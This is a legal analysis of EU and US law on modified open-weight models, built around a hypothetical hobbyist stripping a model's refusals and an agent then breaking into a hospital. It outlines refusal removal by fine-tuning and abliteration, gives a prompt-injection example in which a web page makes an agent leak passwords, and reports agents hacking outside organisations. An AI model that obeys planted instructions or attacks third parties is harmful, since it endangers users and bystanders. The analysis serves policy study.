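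The developer's duties are also limited. It probably used too little computing power for the Act's safety duties to apply automatically, and its licence may exempt it from most of the others. Quite possibly, nobody in the chain had a duty under this chapter to keep the refusals working.

### What providers must do

The Act's categories depend largely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission, which enforces this chapter of the Act through its AI Office, published its interpretation in July 2025 as *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under these guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That amount of compute is typical for a model with a billion weights. A model that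 can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if its training exceeded the threshold.

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public safety, for example. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

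In its answers to common questions, the European Commission lists what each kind of provider has to do:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
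| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

Only the last row is about preventing large-scale harm. The others concern information and copyright.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and usage. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. A developer may sell optional support, but the Commission usually treats collecting personal data in return for access as payment. Many models that people call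 "open source" would fail one of these conditions.

It is unclear whether the hospital developer's licence, which forbids illegal use, counts as open-source. The Commission generally expects an open-source licence to permit use for any purpose. It accepts specific safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. A ban on using the model to attack hospitals would presumably be acceptable, but the Commission does not address a ban on all illegal use, which is much broader. If the licence did not count as open-source, the developer would have to document how it trained and tested the model, but it still would not have to strengthen the model's refusals.

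### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act does not specify when. According to the Commission, a modifier becomes a provider only after a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

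A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six, since each token takes about six operations per weight. If the developer trained its 70-billion-weight model on 7.1 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × 70 billion × 7.1 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That makes it a general-purpose model, but one well below the 10²⁵ line for systemic risk. A modifier would have to use more than 10²⁴ operations to reach the one-third mark. If the hobbyist removed the refusals by fine-tuning on one million tokens, the total is:

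6 × 70 billion × 1 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is over two million times less than the threshold. Because the number of weights is the same in both calculations, the test in effect compares amounts of text. The hobbyist would have to train the model on about 2.4 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. In the 2023 experiment, ten harmful examples were enough to undo the models' refusals, and abliteration can do this without any training.

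If a modifier does not know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the threshold with a fixed one, which depends on whether the original model has systemic risk.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold, in operations | How many times more than the hobbyist used |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ | About 2.4 million |
| Compute unknown; original has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 80,000 |
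| Compute unknown; original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 8 million |

Oddly, the hospital developer could lower the threshold for its modifiers by a factor of 30 just by keeping its figures secret, though the hobbyist would still be far below it.

When somebody merges several models into one, the Commission includes the compute used to train the originals in the total it uses to assess the merged model's systemic risk. If the same method applied to the one-third test, somebody who merged two equally large models in a few minutes could become a provider without training anything, even though somebody who removed a model's refusals would not. The Commission does not say whether the method applies to that test, or how to count compute when the merged models share a base model.

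A modifier who does become a provider has duties only for the change. The documentation need cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary need cover only the data that the modifier used. A modifier who publishes the result under a qualifying open-source licence does not have to provide the documentation either, unless the model has systemic risk. So even if the hobbyist had counted as a provider, the Act would have required a copyright policy and a summary of the fine-tuning data, neither of which would have protected the hospital.

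An unpaid hobbyist might fall outside the rules. Individuals can be providers, and the Commission gives uploading a model to a public hub as an example of placing it on the market. But the Act's definition covers models, including free ones, only if they are supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A person who shares modified models purely as a pastime has a good argument that they are not doing so. The hub is not the provider, since the Commission assigns that role to whoever developed and uploaded the model.

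### Could removing refusals count anyway?

The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission lists a change in systemic risk separately from a change in capabilities. One could therefore argue that a person who removes a model's refusals becomes a provider, however little compute this takes, because the modified model is more likely to help an attacker.

This argument is weak for the hospital model. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and it does not presume that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations has them. Removing the model's refusals does not make it more capable. Unless the Commission had designated it as a model with systemic risk, the hobbyist would have no such risk to change.

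The answer is less clear for a model that already has systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to classify such a model as free of systemic risk, which suggests that it thinks the risk depends on what the model can do. By that reasoning, removing the model's refusals may not change the risk much. But the Commission also expects developers to use safeguards to reduce the risk, and removing them reverses that reduction.

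The Commission shifts duties to a modifier because it holds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This reasoning counts against shifting duties to someone who removes a model's refusals. Any developer that publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove them, because thousands of such copies already exist.

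The European Commission states the test more firmly in its answers to common questions than in its guidelines. In the answers, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one third of the original compute. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, exceeding one third under the guidelines only creates a presumption, and the degree of change still needs a case-by-case assessment. Neither of the Commission's texts is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

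If the court treated removing refusals as a significant change, an individual uploader would have to notify the Commission, test the model and assess its EU-wide risks. Few hobbyists could do this, so the ruling would in practice ban people subject to EU law from publishing uncensored copies of the most capable models.

### What stays with the developer

When a modification falls below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies who must ensure that the altered model complies. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, infers that the original provider remains responsible. It also warns that fine-tuning can give a model different biases and risks, and that companies using the new version may not find out if nobody updates the documentation.

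The hospital developer remains responsible, but if its licence qualifies for the exemption, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

A developer whose model has systemic risk has far more obligations. It must keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life, including after release. It must also report serious incidents, and the Commission includes incidents that a model leads to only indirectly. The developer might therefore have to report an attack on a hospital that used an uncensored copy of the model, if it learned of the attack. The Commission could order the developer to recall the model, but a recall would not remove private copies of the weights.

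Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of more specific commitments. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, signatories commit to safeguards that withstand pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. This is a demanding standard for open-weight developers, given that Hossain and colleagues defeated the safeguards of every model they tested. It may be more realistic for developers, before release, to test a version of the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

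A developer that does not sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission warns that such developers may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to their models.

### What falls on the startup

The startup is the provider of an AI system, which the Act treats separately from the model inside it. The heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

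The Act classifies a system as high-risk largely by its intended purpose, so a coding agent does not become high-risk merely because a customer could use it to attack a network. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that this purpose can be hard to discern for agents and other general-purpose systems. If another company adapted the startup's agent to screen job applicants, that company could become the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of the one-third test for models.

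For now, the startup's clearest duty is to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, which the Act has required of interactive systems since August 2026. That duty does not help the hospital. The startup might also struggle to find out what the altered model can and cannot do. An exempt developer must publish basic information about the original model's capabilities and limitations, but the hobbyist has no duty to add anything about the altered copy.

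The startup could also become the model's provider without training anything. Suppose the developer had released its model only outside the EU and had clearly ruled out any use inside it. If the startup then built the model into a product for EU customers, the Commission would treat the startup as the model's provider. The exclusion in the developer's terms would shift the provider's duties to the startup, however little the startup had changed the model.

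Modified open-weight models have done the clearest harm through sexual images, and the Act now has a rule on these that does not depend on compute. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. Because the ban concerns systems, it is less certain how it affects someone who uploads only a model's weights.

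### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The Commission does not appear to have revised its July 2025 guidelines, and it still referred providers to them when it announced enforcement.

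According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough. It soon began making formal requests, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first of them to 24 August.

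The best-known cases concern large developers and their own models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents, since lawyers argue that its research exemption exempts testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices.

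None of these reports involves a downstream modifier. But the AI Office's requests to leading developers covered how they monitor the use of their models. An open-weight developer would have trouble answering questions about how it monitors the use of private copies.

### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission wanted to spare most people who adapt models from a provider's duties. In its answers to common questions, it presents the high threshold as support for innovation, allowing developers to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". It expects a modification that uses a third of the original model's training compute to change the model enough to justify new documentation, and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. It made the threshold relative to the original compute to avoid discouraging work on small models, which take less compute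 to modify. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

Critics respond that a modification can use little compute and still be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* says the compute threshold may be useful for some modifications, such as fine-tuning, but may miss others that substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that modifiers can create risks by improving a model's capabilities or compromising its safety features, which can make rules for the original developers ineffective.

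The critics are right that training compute is a poor way to judge the removal of refusals. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities, and it is a much worse proxy for whether safeguards still work. Removing a model's refusals mostly exposes what it could already do, whereas training it on trillions of extra tokens probably teaches it something new. The amount of compute used to remove refusals is therefore almost useless for judging the effect.

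The Commission has a strong practical case for its threshold, though, because a much lower one would bring in thousands of modifiers and the AI Office has few people to supervise them. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

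Lowering the compute threshold would not separate harmful changes from useful ones. To catch the hobbyist, the Commission would have to reduce the threshold by a factor of more than two million, which would also catch a hospital that fine-tunes the same model on a million tokens of medical notes. Telling the two apart requires testing what the modification does to the model, so some proposals, including one from the legal scholar Hacker, would supplement the compute threshold with a check for new or greater risks.

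## What does the Cyber Resilience Act ask of open-source stewards, and does it reach model weights?

The AI Act's threshold for modifications is based mainly on computing power, and removing a model's refusals uses far too little to reach it. The test in the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, is how a change affects a product's security, however small the edit. The Act also defines open-source software stewards, which are organisations that provide ongoing support for free software without selling it. That description seems to fit many companies that publish open-weight models.

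However, the Act probably adds little in the hospital example. A file of weights probably does not count as software under the Act, and a model without refusals is probably not insecure in the Act's sense. Only the startup is likely to have substantial duties, and those mainly protect its customers, not the people a customer might attack.

### Purpose and timetable

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses two problems. Many digital products have security flaws that their makers fix late or not at all, and buyers have too little information to choose secure ones. The Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and design it to meet the Act's essential requirements. They must also deal with newly found flaws for at least five years, unless people are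 likely to stop using the product sooner.

The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report some weeks later (Fermigier, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The reporting duty applies even to products that were already on sale. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

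The European Commission's draft guidance from March 2026, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, uses dozens of invented cases to explain how the Commission reads the Act. The Commission published the final version on 27 July and announced it in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The draft is still useful for understanding the Commission's reasoning, but some of its positions changed in the final version, and neither version is binding.

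### Manufacturers, stewards and everyone else

The Act applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include free ones. Its text, as reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, defines a manufacturer as a person or organisation that develops a product, or has others develop it, and markets it under its own name, "whether for payment, monetisation or free of charge". *Securing the Intangibles*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, uses the example of a company that gives away software to promote its business.

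The EU regards publishing open-source software as a commercial activity only if the publisher makes money from it. A publisher can make money by charging for the software, by selling other services through it, or by requiring users to hand over personal data. Voluntary donations normally do not count, but a publisher who gives security updates only to donors is in effect charging a price.

Businesses depend on a lot of open-source software that nobody sells, so lawmakers created the steward category to avoid leaving it out of the Act entirely. Under Article 3(14), a steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, not an individual. It must aim to give sustained, systematic support to the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities, and ensure that they remain viable. The law firm BCLP considers the definition broad enough to cover the Eclipse,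 Linux and Apache foundations. In its draft, the European Commission gives the example of a company that publishes a free library for building user interfaces and also uses it in a product it sells. That company is the library's steward and the product's manufacturer.

Many AI companies publish a model's weights and also sell access to the same model, so it matters whether one company can be both manufacturer and steward of the same software. Fermigier found that the Act's language versions differ on this. The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude every manufacturer. The French text excludes only the manufacturer of the supported product. The Commission's final guidance goes further than either and allows a company to be the manufacturer of a paid edition and the steward of the free one. Fermigier notes that the Commission could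 revise that position.

The Act places no duties on people who contribute code to projects that others control, or on individuals who publish open-source software without making money from it.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties | Can authorities impose fines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Anyone who markets a product under their own name in the course of business | Assess risks, meet the security requirements, fix flaws, report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Yes |
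| Steward | An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software it does not sell | Adopt a security policy, cooperate with authorities, sometimes report | No |
| Contributor, or individual publisher who makes no money | Most hobbyists | None | No |

### What stewards must do

Article 24 requires a steward to document a security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. The steward must also cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the Act.

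Under the European Commission's draft, a steward's reporting duties grow with the support it gives. A foundation that only manages a project's brand and collects donations has no reporting duties. If it also runs the project's servers, it must report severe incidents affecting the software's security. If it supplies engineers as well, it must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities that it learns about and, where appropriate, tell users.

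Under Article 64(10), authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking any of these rules, as the European Commission confirms on its page about open-source software. Small manufacturers are exempt only from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

This light regime came about after open-source developers objected to the original proposal in 2022, largely because they feared that a broad definition of commercial activity would cover them. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* reports that a group of foundations then helped to revise the text. Mike Milinkovich, head of the Eclipse Foundation, said that "the open source community was listened to". In the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, the European Union says that the rules should suit the way people develop freely shared software, which contributes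 to research and innovation, but that some of this software is too important for security to go without any oversight. Because stewards have fewer duties than manufacturers, they may not put the CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU requirements, on the software they support.

The regime's basic design is sound because it asks for security work from organisations able to do it, without threatening volunteers with fines. But it covers only organisations, and individuals maintain and publish most open-source projects, as CPANSec, a security group for the Perl programming language's software archive, told the Commission. CPANSec added that its own community had no suitable foundation to act as steward. The same gap would exist for modified models, because many come from individuals using pseudonyms.

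Open-source groups also want more from the companies that use their work. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix, but has no mandatory deadline for sharing the fix. Rico (2026), in *Minutes from the Cyber Resilience SIG meeting on 2026-08-17*, records that this was still a concern after the final guidance came out.

### Are model weights software?

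Whether the developer of an open-weight model could be a steward or a manufacturer depends first on whether the weights are software. The Act counts only computer code as software but does not define "computer code". In its draft, the European Commission explained that the term can generally mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language.

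Model weights are data rather than executable code. They are numbers that a separate program, run by the processor, combines with the user's input. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals mention "software and data" that people share openly, which suggests that lawmakers distinguished between the two. However, the Act's definition of open-source software covers only software.

Weights might still count as computer code. The Commission wrote "generally", so its two examples may not be the only kinds. Weights also determine how a product behaves, much as code does, so a court might hesitate to exclude them from a security law. Model releases often include more than weights, and the code supplied with Llama models, for example, is software whether or not the weights are.

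No official text settles whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers model weights. The Act's definitions mention neither AI models nor weights. The consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) notes that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act. Without such guidance, the more natural reading is that a weights file on its own is not software.

Whether the Act covers model weights matters less once a company has built the model into an app. The app is clearly software, and its manufacturer has to secure the whole product, including anything the model can make it do.

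### Would an open-weight model count as open source?

If a court did treat weights as software, the developer's duties would depend on whether the model was open source. Under the Act, software is open source only if its source code is openly shared and its licence grants every right needed to access, use, change and redistribute it freely. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, under the final guidance, "openly shared" means available to the public and not just to paying customers.

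It is hard to say what counts as a model's source code. Programmers usually write source code and then convert it into a program that a computer can run. AI developers produce weights by running training code on training data, so by analogy the training code and data are the source, and the weights resemble the finished program. Llama would then fail a requirement to share source code because Meta withholds its training code, though a fuller release such as OLMo might meet it.

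The European Commission's reasoning could lead to a different result. Its draft argued that people cannot practically modify software or meaningfully reuse it without the source code. People routinely modify open-weight models without the training code or data, so one could argue that the weights serve the same purpose as source code. This argument is weakened because the recitals also describe open-source software as developed and maintained openly, while many AI companies train a model in private and publish only the result.

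The AI Act's open-source exemption refers specifically to weights. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such wording, so a model could be open source under one law but not the other.

Licences that restrict use raise a second difficulty. In its draft on the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission expected users to be able to use the software "without undue restriction", but it did not list acceptable licences. A ban on all commercial use would almost certainly not meet this standard. The hospital developer's ban on illegal use has a better chance, since it forbids only what the law already forbids. The Commission accepts some safety restrictions in open-source licences under the AI Act, but its draft on the Cyber Resilience Act contains no similar exception.

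Oddly, failing to qualify as open source could leave a developer with more duties:

| Are the weights software? | Is the model open source? | Does the developer make money from the release? | Developer's likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | None, as far as the weights are concerned |
| Yes | Yes | No | Steward if it meets the other conditions, otherwise none |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually manufacturer |
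| Yes | No | Yes, or it gives the model away for business reasons | Manufacturer |

A company that published its weights for free but kept its training data secret could therefore have the full duties of a manufacturer. If it also published the data, it might be a steward at most. This distinction would reward openness, but publishing the training data would not make the model's refusals harder to remove.

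A company that sells access to a model does not necessarily make money from the free weights. The Commission's draft gives the example of a free VPN, a tool for private internet connections, which counts as commercial because users can buy access to more servers through it, so the free software brings in paid business. Downloaded weights work without any paid service, so they seem closer to the free edition of a program that the company also sells. This is an inference, since the example did not concern AI.

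Developers may avoid the Act's main duties in any case because of when they release their models. Under the Commission's guidance, all copies of a software version enter the market when the manufacturer first offers it for download. A model released before 11 December 2027 would therefore be subject only to the reporting duties, no matter how many people downloaded it later, unless someone substantially modified it. If weights are software, this covers every open-weight model that companies have commercially released so far.

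### Is a missing refusal a vulnerability?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". This definition fits missing refusals poorly, as two attacks involving the startup's coding agent show.

In the first case, an outsider hides instructions on a web page. The agent reads the page while working for an honest customer, follows the instructions and sends the customer's passwords to the outsider. The Act exists to prevent this kind of problem, where an outsider exploits a weakness in a product to harm its user.

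In the second case, a customer tells the agent to break into a hospital, and it does. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it has kept its user's data safe, but it has harmed a third party.

The Act's definition of a security incident supports the same reading, since it covers events that harm a product's ability to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. The break-in harms the hospital's ability to protect its data and functions, but not the agent's. A broader reading would also cause problems for legitimate security tools such as network scanners, because few people would call it a flaw that a scanner works for whoever runs it.

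Some arguments support the broader reading. The European Union warns in the Act's recitals that a connected product can help malicious actors enter a network and move through it. In its draft, the European Commission asked manufacturers to consider whether an update weakens existing safeguards or allows new forms of misuse. Breaking into computers is a foreseeable misuse of a coding agent that never refuses.

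Still, these passages fit the narrower reading better. The recital is about insecure products that let attackers in, such as a poorly protected device on an office network. The Commission's questions are about whether an update changes the product's own security risks. No official text addresses whether a model's refusal to help with crime is a security feature, but the Act's wording suggests that it is not.

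Removing a model's refusals might also create an ordinary security vulnerability. If the edit makes the model more willing to follow instructions hidden in a web page, the agent becomes easier to hijack. The startup would have to test the altered model to find out whether this had happened.

### When does a modifier become a manufacturer?

Under Article 22, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the essential security requirements or changes the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it.

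Whether a change is substantial depends on its effect on security risk, not its size. In its draft guidance, the European Commission gave the example of an app that gains a "remember me" option for logging in. This small feature stores login data on the device, where an attacker could steal it, so the change is substantial if the manufacturer had not considered that risk. Thomas Murray confirms that the final guidance uses the same test.

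Judging a modification by its effect suits open-weight models much better than the AI Act's one-third threshold does, but it helps only if the Cyber Resilience Act recognises that effect. If a model's refusals are not a security feature, removing them does not affect compliance with the Act's security requirements.

A modifier might still change the model's intended purpose. The Commission's draft treats a dashboard that displays data from machines as having a new purpose if it later gains the ability to control them. The same principle could apply to someone who turned a general assistant into a product advertised for offensive hacking. Someone who only removed the refusals could reasonably argue that the purpose was unchanged, since the model would still answer questions, including some it previously refused.

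The final guidance also reduces what a modifier has to do. According to Orrick, if the change does not affect the security of the product as a whole, the modifier's duties cover only the modified parts. The Commission also dropped a draft requirement that manufacturers who substantially update a product from before December 2027 bring all of it into line with the Act. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the revisions, partly because they reduce the risk that routine security fixes create disproportionate burdens.

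Article 22 would most plausibly apply to a company that sold downloads of an open-weight model it had altered for hacking, but a court would first have to decide that weights are software.

### The hospital case, actor by actor

The developer published its model before December 2027, so at present it could have only reporting duties, even if a court treated the developer as a manufacturer. The break-in would probably not trigger those duties, because the customer did not exploit a flaw in the model.

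A model hub is probably not the steward of most models that strangers upload to it. The recitals list hosting software as a form of sustained support, but a steward must support specific products and keep them viable, and a hub does neither for most of these models. In the draft, the European Commission gave the example of a public repository that hosts an individual's free software library, and concluded that the repository had no obligations. Applying this to a model hub is a fairly safe inference. A hub could still be the steward or manufacturer of software that it publishes itself.

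The hobbyist most clearly falls outside the Act. An individual cannot be a steward, and someone who shares models as a pastime and charges nothing is not supplying them in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's examples of individual developers all concern open-source software, and the altered model may not be open source, but this should not matter because the Act covers only commercial supply. The Act could apply if the hobbyist began giving new versions only to people who donated.

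The startup's duties depend on how it delivers the agent, even though the hospital would suffer the same damage either way. According to Orrick, under the final guidance the Act covers software that customers download or install, but usually not software that runs remotely. The startup is therefore a manufacturer if customers install its program on their own computers, but it probably has no duties under the Act if they use the agent only through a web browser.

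From December 2027, the startup will have to assess the security of the whole installed version, including the parts it did not make, and list the software's components in a bill of materials. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source ones, so that these do not compromise the product's security. The startup does not become responsible for whether each component complies with the Act by itself, but it is still responsible for the product's security if a flaw comes from a free component.

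If weights are not software, the due diligence rule, read literally, would not cover the hobbyist's file, because the Act defines a component as software or hardware. The startup would still have to consider the altered model when it assessed the whole product, so the practical difference may be small.

It is less clear how much checking is enough. The minutes that Rico circulated recommend the advice on assessing risk in technical guidance from the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, but note that the guidance does not define due diligence. For an altered model, a sensible minimum would be to find out who changed it and how, check the files for hidden code, and test whether outsiders can hijack the agent more easily than they could with the original. If the startup found a flaw in a component, it would have to tell whoever maintains that component, though the hobbyist would be free to ignore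 the message.

Good due diligence of this kind would protect the startup's customers, but it would not require the startup to stop a customer from attacking a hospital. The startup could comply fully while selling an agent that refuses no requests. The startup would probably not have to report the break-in either. The Act puts no duties on the customer as a user, so the attack itself is a matter for criminal law.

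However, if the agent got in through a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software, that flaw is now an actively exploited vulnerability. The software's maker, though outside the chain, would have 24 hours from learning of it to send the authorities a first warning. After the attack, the Act might therefore require more of that company than of anyone who supplied the agent or its model.

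## What do liability law and US AI statutes say about modified models?

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act set duties that apply before anything goes wrong, while liability law decides who pays afterwards. In the EU, new product liability rules will soon let a patient injured because of the break-in claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. These rules protect only human beings, so the hospital will not be able to use them. In the United States, the patient and the hospital would both rely mainly on negligence law, which judges have built up from cases about things like cars, guns and factory machines.

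Under either system, the startup is easier to hold liable than the developer. The recent state laws on advanced AI change little, since they apply only to models trained with over 30 times as much computing power as the one in the example.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old rules still govern earlier products. Each EU country has to turn the directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

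Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable without being at fault. A claimant must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software is a product under the directive however the manufacturer supplies it. The directive therefore covers the agent even if the startup offers it only through a web browser, though doing so would probably take the startup outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The directive excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and does not mention model weights, so it is again unclear whether a weights file is a product on its own. But a component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that someone builds into a product. Once the altered model is part of the agent, the startup is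 liable for the model's defects whether or not weights are software.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, victims can claim from the company but not from the volunteer who wrote the software. A university that publishes weights for research is probably exempt. A company that gives weights away to attract customers is less likely to be, because free supply can still be commercial.

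The European Parliament and Council allow compensation only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data that is not used for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. A patient whose records the attacker published would have to rely on data protection law instead.

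When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. No contract can limit what they owe the victim, so the "as is" disclaimers common in open-source licences would not protect a developer from an injured patient's claim.

### When does an altered model become someone else's product?

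Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. This rule does not apply to the hobbyist, because the upload was not commercial, but it might apply to a company that sold altered weights.

Where existing product safety rules set a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares several of these rules. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Where no threshold exists, the directive's own test applies. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must also increase the risk, create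 a new hazard or change the nature of the hazard.

Removing refusals plausibly increases the risk, and a model that answers requests it used to refuse arguably performs differently. In the related debate over the AI Act, the scholars Hacker and Holweg classed jailbreaking and similar interventions as substantial modifications, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). But a developer that tests a version of its model without refusals before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has foreseen the change, so under the condition about foresight the modification might not be substantial. A company selling the altered copy could then avoid being treated as its manufacturer because the developer had been careful.

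The requirement that the change happen outside the manufacturer's control is harder to apply. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and open-weight licences usually let anyone modify the model, so a claimant could argue that the developer consented to the change. If that argument succeeded, the developer would lose its most useful defence, that the defect arose after release.

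The developer could reply that permission to adapt a model is not consent to remove its safeguards, especially if the licence forbids illegal use. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to prohibit it, which supports a narrow idea of consent. That passage concerns components, though, and expressly permitting modification goes further than failing to prohibit it. The developer's position is probably the better one, but no court has ruled on it. A cautious developer might therefore state in its licence that it does not consent to the removal of safeguards, even if it could never enforce the term.

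A manufacturer also keeps control of a product while it can supply updates, and it can be liable for failing to supply those needed for safety. An open-weight developer would probably meet this duty by publishing repaired weights, because a manufacturer is not liable for updates whose installation it cannot control.

### The AI liability law that the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped organisations as well as individuals by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about some AI systems and, in certain cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission officially withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge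 by EU lawmakers* that the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to contest the withdrawal.

The dispute has since revived, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members asked for a new liability law. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act provides for duties and fines but not for compensation, so it does not help the hospital. The withdrawn proposal would not have guaranteed compensation either, since the hospital would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

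### Negligence in the United States

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The details vary by state. No American court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable for a modified copy of its open-weight model, so the best guide is how courts have treated other products.

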